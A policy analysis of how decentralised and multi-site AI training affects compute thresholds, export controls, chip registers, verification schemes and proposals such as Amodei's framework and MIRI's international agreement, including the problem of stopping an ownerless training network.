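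Ball thinks distributed training makes matters worse because developers can divide 10<sup>26</sup> operations in many ways. SB 1047 would have made data centres check the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train a model the bill covered. Ball argues that anyone who wants to avoid the checks can learn from such a limit how small to keep each job.

That is a good objection to customer checks and to cluster definitions like the one in Executive Order 14110. It is much weaker against a rule on the total computation used to train a model, because the total stays the same however a developer divides it. The problem Ball describes is finding out the total, which a law could address by requiring cloud companies to share records. The argument that efficient models fall below thresholds seems more serious, since it applies to honest developers too.

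Ball didn't expect OpenAI or other leading companies to hide their runs, and he thought it unlikely that training would ever resemble Folding@home. He also said nobody knew whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. The experiments with three public supercomputers and with two generations of Google's chips have since shown that both are possible, at least on a small scale.

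In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, who studied the limits of large clusters with Schneider-Joseph, calls it almost impossible to train a frontier model on ordinary computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Each connection adds a delay, and training larger models requires sending more data.

The 2026 runs don't refute Erdil, because Covenant-72B used powerful servers that few people own and Pluralis-8B was tiny by frontier standards. But they show that an unreliable network can train a moderately sized model, so his argument is about scale and could weaken if these networks grew.

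In the same article, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz gave a different reply, saying that only around a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply enough computing power for a frontier model, even if they combined several sites. A government would therefore have a short list of companies to watch, however many buildings each one used. This supports placing duties on named developers and on the cloud companies that rent them chips. The argument is weaker for models just above the EU's threshold, which many more companies could train because they take far fewer chips than a frontier model.

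Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument because it needs less communication between chips. Cursor has since shown that reinforcement learning can run across three regions with a very large model. But the trainer stayed in one place and a known company ran the project, so rules on total computation would apply as usual.

### Why the number of chips still matters

Kryś and colleagues take the threat of divided runs seriously but argue that the amount of computing power still matters. Low-communication training changes how developers can arrange their chips, but not how many they need. Large companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers discover, and they can better afford expensive parts such as fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect these companies to stay ahead and export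 controls to remain useful.

In experiments on training over slow links, using more replicas generally required more computation to reach the same quality, so a country with a limited supply of chips would use up that supply faster by training this way. Export controls also apply when a chip is sold abroad, before anyone decides which building to put it in.

Export controls would still become somewhat less effective. Ball notes that Chinese developers have an extra reason to improve distributed training, because American export controls limit their access to chips. If they could combine chips scattered among many small data centres, they could train larger models with the hardware they already had. The controls would still limit the total supply of chips, but the scattering of that supply would no longer add to their effect. If many people contributed gaming cards they had bought years earlier,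 controls on new sales would have little immediate effect.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could pay more attention to the links inside a server and the speed of a chip's memory. This makes sense because the methods that reduce traffic between distant replicas do little to speed up the work inside each one, where tensor parallelism still needs very fast links. But such a rule would also depend on current training methods, and DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when it had chips with slower links.

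### Amodei's proposals for frontier labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed federal rules that would mostly apply to named companies. An earlier version, from June 2026, also used a computation threshold. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), outside testers would have had to examine frontier models above that threshold, and the government could have blocked unsafe releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the tests would have covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

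The November version, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), goes further by calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. It would let the government block risky training as well as releases. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

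Spreading a run across several sites would hardly affect these proposals. Evaluators inside a company could ask about all its data centres, and they might be best placed to notice that several sites were working on one model. An order to stop training would go to the company, which would have to stop the run everywhere. The waiting period depends on how strong a model is and what the lab uses it for, not on where the chips are.

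The proposals would be much less effective for a network with no central lab. An organiser such as Pluralis could admit evaluators, but a group of strangers running the same software has no shared office where evaluators could work. This is a problem for the future because training runs over the internet are still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs.

The level at which Congress set any threshold would matter sooner. Amodei's colleague Jared Kaplan says a lab could stay at the frontier without a single run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If he is right, a federal law that copied California's figure might exempt the models that Amodei wants tested. Defining a frontier lab by its total computing power or spending on AI would avoid this, and the way the lab divided its runs would no longer matter.

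None of these proposals is law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump in opposing regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but the White House could resist it. Amodei's ideas also need more support. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

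## How training could be detected and verified when it is spread out

A rule on total computation covers every site a developer uses, but overseers still have to find the sites and check what the chips are doing. They can look for large buildings, track chips, or learn from people and financial records. Spreading a run across more sites makes each building harder to spot, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips, and more people usually know something about the run.

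### Buildings and electricity

Satellites can already find large data centres. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large footprint, electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Electricity records are another clue, and governments can share them more easily than most intelligence. Neither method reveals what the chips are computing, so inspectors have to visit any site that looks suspicious.

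The value of these methods depends on the size of each site. A run as large as Grok 4's would need about 100,000 H100s for 100 days, running at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed. The table divides those chips equally among different numbers of sites. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily overseers could find a cluster of each size.

| Sites | H100s per site | Power per site, before cooling | Finding a site |
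|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 125 MW | Easy |
| 10 | 10,000 | 12.5 MW | Probably fairly easy |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.25 MW | Unclear |
| More than 1,000 | Under 100 | Under 0.125 MW | Possibly quite difficult |

These are judgements, not measured detection rates, and the table leaves out the extra computation that more replicas may need. Still, they suggest that satellites would remain useful for a training run spread across ten sites but might be of little use for one spread across hundreds.

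Once inspectors are inside one site, they may be able to find others. Replicas have to exchange updates, so the site's network records should show where it regularly sends large amounts of data.

### Registers and random checks

Because so few companies make advanced chips, a register could record each chip when it leaves the factory and each time it changes owner. No such international register exists. Manufacturers, distributors and server makers have sales records that could help governments trace chips already in use, but those records have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

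Overseers wouldn't need to inspect every chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking the location and owner of random samples, from manufacture to destruction. If a share f of the registered chips is missing from its declared locations, the chance that n random checks find at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

The 100,000 H100s in the example above were about 0.64% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If they were all missing, 500 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip. That chance is the same whether the run uses one building or a hundred, although inspectors might have to travel more with more sites.

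Random checks are much less useful for small runs. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 117 H100s for 100 days. Overseers would need about 400,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one of these chips. For both large and small runs, the register has to be nearly complete, because nobody would notice if an unregistered chip went missing.

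### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip could also help prove its location. In one approach, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Light takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, so a chip that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location, often enough to show which country the chip is in, but not which building.

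The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to meet the act's requirements: inspections, statements from companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require one of these methods for exported chips (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

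People disagree about whether location signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

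The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Supporters want to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other chip measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and a Senate committee had passed by October. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures that committee members want in the final defence bill, which Political Wire called a significant endorsement (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

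Even if it passes, the act would do little to reveal a training run spread across the United States, because it covers only exported chips. A chip's location also doesn't show which other chips it is working with. The act would mainly make export controls easier to enforce, although the same technology could later support a wider register of chips.

### Licences built into hardware

A hardware licence would let a chip run at full speed only if it regularly received a new digital permission. If overseers stopped issuing permissions, the chip would slow down or stop working. A licence stays with the chip, so it would be just as useful if a run were spread across more sites. Overseers could also stop a run without anyone entering the buildings.

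Chips don't yet have licences secure enough for this. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with some of the security features that licences would need, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, after which companies would have to make new chips or modify old ones.

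Licences could also give one government the power to disable another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. That would make abuse less likely but slow the response to a dangerous training run.

### People and purchase records

Training a large model involves many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529, without counting most of those who built and maintained the data centres. Overseers could interview these people or let them report violations confidentially. Governments already use both methods in other fields, so they could extend them to AI fairly quickly.

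Spreading out a run may make personnel-based methods more useful, because each site needs technicians, suppliers and often a landlord. But many of these people would know only about their own site, so overseers would have to combine their accounts. Baker and colleagues think these methods could still work for a run across thousands of consumer devices, because so many people would be involved. They also warn that AI could reduce the number of staff a developer needs, leaving fewer potential witnesses.

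Purchase records can link sites that look separate. An overseer could compare orders for chips, cooling equipment and network hardware, or require cloud companies to share records on their large customers. Shared records are probably the most direct way to detect a run divided between several providers. Cloud companies would need rules about who could see these records, because they contain commercial secrets.

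Inspections can test conclusions drawn from records. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits and argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. That criticism seems right, and it matters more when inspectors have too many sites to visit each one often.

Another American proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give people who report smuggling a share of the resulting fines. It was introduced in the Senate in 2025, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports on a plan to add three measures to the defence bill, but this act doesn't appear to be one of them. The three seem to be the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act.

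### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues' working paper, written mainly at the research organisation RAND, explains how rival governments could check compliance with an agreement on large-scale AI. Companies would confidentially declare their large clusters and what they use them for. Overseers would then need to establish four things:

- The chips did the work that the company declared.
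- That work followed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- No large undeclared clusters exist.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sets of methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle establish all four points, so one layer could make up for weaknesses in another. The last column of the table is based on how each layer works, not on any test.

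| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Effect of using more sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the programs and data they run | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough | Little, if every chip has the features |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware | More places to equip and inspect |
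| Sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers repeat parts of it | Important methods are still incomplete | More places to equip and inspect |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff confidentially report violations | Could start soon | More potential witnesses |
| Interviews | Overseers question staff about declared work | Could start soon | More people to question |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for evidence without the company's help | Already exists | More people and messages to investigate |

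The sensor layer makes it possible to check whether a company's declared training accounts for all of its chip use. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 1 million chip-days. If power readings show that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared training should have taken only 800,000 chip-days, the company has to explain the other 200,000. Trusted computers can also repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to check that they give the declared results.

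These audits can work at any declared site, however many there are. Spreading out a run mainly makes it harder to establish that no undeclared clusters exist, and very accurate sensors in declared data centres wouldn't make up for a poor search for undeclared ones.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements to the six layers. They say decentralised training makes inspections less effective, but whistleblower programmes and random checks on chips could work even if a developer used fairly small clusters. The chip features, taps and sensors would lose much of their value if thousands of consumer devices could train a dangerous model, because those methods focus on specialised AI chips.

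The design covers work that needs thousands of high-end chips for several months, wherever the chips are. But Baker and colleagues count a group of chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls it, so the design fits a company with many data centres better than a network with no owner.

### An agreement to ban large training runs

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose much stricter limits. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, until developers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce three levels of control:

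| Training computation | Rule | Models that would fall in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed | Small research models |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 |

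The ban would start at a hundredth of the computation threshold in California's SB 53. Developers could add at most 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training to a model that existed before the agreement.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would register every cluster with more computing capacity or chip memory than 16 H100s. Governments would have 120 days to report each cluster's location, chips and connections, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to keep these chips in declared facilities and give two weeks' notice before moving them. Inspectors could visit the facilities, and cameras, power readings or on-chip features could help check what the chips were doing.

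The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where the ban begins. An unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model easily, but would be very slow to train a banned one.

Chips in different buildings still count as one cluster under the definition if their connections exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Google's test across four regions would count under the second condition, even though its links were much slower than 25 gigabits per second. The cluster definition in Biden's executive order would not have covered those links.

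Other parts of the agreement rely on large sites. It would bar governments from keeping AI chips in so many places that monitoring became impractical, and it might require owners of small registered clusters to move them into larger facilities. It would also let overseers slow the connections between chips so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones, though low-communication training makes this method less reliable.

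The coalition would also restrict research that could undermine verification. This might well include work on low-communication training, even work meant only to let universities combine their computers. That would be a serious drawback, and compliance with a research ban would also be hard to check.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement, and suggest starting with voluntary information sharing between the United States and China. Their plan still illustrates how much oversight a very low threshold would require. A training run at their limit would be so small that satellites would help little in detecting it, even if all its chips were in one room.

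### What smaller limits would cost ordinary users

Few individuals would own a registered cluster under this agreement, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Universities and small companies would be more likely to own one. Three servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, would count as a cluster. The owner might have to move the servers to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as many researchers already do with rented chips.

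Training a medium-sized model would become much harder. To use more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a laboratory would have to show the coalition all its training code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and have inspectors from the United States and China present to approve the run.

Registration would be a particular problem for volunteer networks. The machines in the Pluralis run worked together over a network and had a combined capacity of about 30 H100s. Under a strict reading, someone who contributed a single gaming card would have been part of a registered cluster and would have had to keep the card in a declared facility. Each group of eight B200s in Covenant AI's run was equivalent to about 18 H100s, so it would have counted as a registered cluster on its own.

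The limit might also have to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and less than 1 after three to keep the same level of control. The rules would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring them undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one reason they propose restricting research on algorithms.

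Baker and colleagues avoid most of these drawbacks by covering only training runs that use thousands of chips. Their system would leave hobbyists and most universities alone, but it would miss smaller runs that might become dangerous as algorithms improve.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, people who work at the leading AI companies called for tools that could support an agreement to slow development in "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wanted the US government to help make a slowdown possible if it became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

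thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes the letter's main request. It asks the government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This would build on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models.

The request doesn't specify whether those tools should track buildings, chips or people. A company could use a powerful model for its own research without releasing it, so overseers would need to know about internal training and use as well as releases. For the companies whose staff signed the letter, inspections and interviews could provide some of that information before new chip technology is ready.

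### Who could stop a network with no owner

Nobody has yet trained a large model on a network with no organiser. Every existing network depends on people or companies that control something the training run needs, and an authority could ask each of them to act.

| Who | What an authority could ask of them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser | End the run or remove machines | Pluralis, which controlled admission |
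| Providers of shared services | Stop storing or passing on updates | Cloudflare, which stored updates for Covenant-72B |
| Those who control rewards | Stop paying contributors | Whoever controls payments on Bittensor |
| Owners of machines | Disconnect them | The 176 operators in the Pluralis run |
| Governments | Stop participation within their borders | Members of the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose |

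If the organiser and central services disappeared, responsibility would fall mainly on the contributors and their governments. A person who lends one graphics card can't easily know how much computation the whole run has used, so it would seem unfair to hold them responsible for the entire model. A law could instead require contributors to join only runs that somebody has declared to a regulator. Governments would still have to cooperate, because contributors could be in many countries.

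Authorities might be able to slow a run without reaching every contributor. Pluralis found that learning slowed when more than about 15% of the machines missed an exchange, but its public run soon recovered after a large group left. To stop a run for good, authorities would have to keep acting, especially if new contributors kept joining. Stopping the network also wouldn't remove any copies of the finished model that participants already had.

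This is why Kryś and colleagues worry about networks with nobody in charge to obey a shutdown order. They also worry that dangerous capabilities could spread to more people.

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, recognises this difficulty in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). The "no-off problem" is that no single party can halt a model that many people trained together. Long still argues that such networks would reduce the risks of frontier AI, because they would be more transparent than today's companies, share control among more people and give more people access.

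Pluralis's own run offers some support for the claim about transparency, because it had a public dashboard, whereas frontier companies rarely say how much computation they use. But Pluralis chose to publish that information, and a different network might not. Even when outsiders can watch a run, they may not be able to stop it.

Shared control could help if contributors left when they thought a run had become dangerous. Enough of them would have to agree, and others would have to decline to replace them, which they might not do if the network paid well. People offered more machines to the Pluralis run than it could accept, so replacements were probably available.

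Long's argument also supports Pluralis's business, which depends on people joining such networks. The argument may still be right, but it is untested, because no network has yet had to decide whether to stop training a dangerous model. An organiser could make it more convincing by setting rules, before training begins, for when to halt and giving several independent people the power to enforce them.

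### The case for dispersal

Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralised training could prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. It could also make more data available without its owners having to hand it over. Several hospitals, for example, might train one model together while each kept its patient records on its own computers. They would still need safeguards, because the model updates they share can reveal information about those records.

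A company that spreads training across its own data centres doesn't share power in this way. A few people may still control a network whose hardware has many owners, as the dispute over Bittensor illustrates. The benefit depends on who can change or stop the training and who can use the finished model.

Verification can concentrate power too. Baker and colleagues warn that overseers could misuse the information they collect or the ability to disable chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse their system, but they think the current path is worse because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. Their register would still give governments detailed knowledge of fairly small computers. This danger is a good reason to set the monitoring threshold no lower than the risk from smaller models requires.
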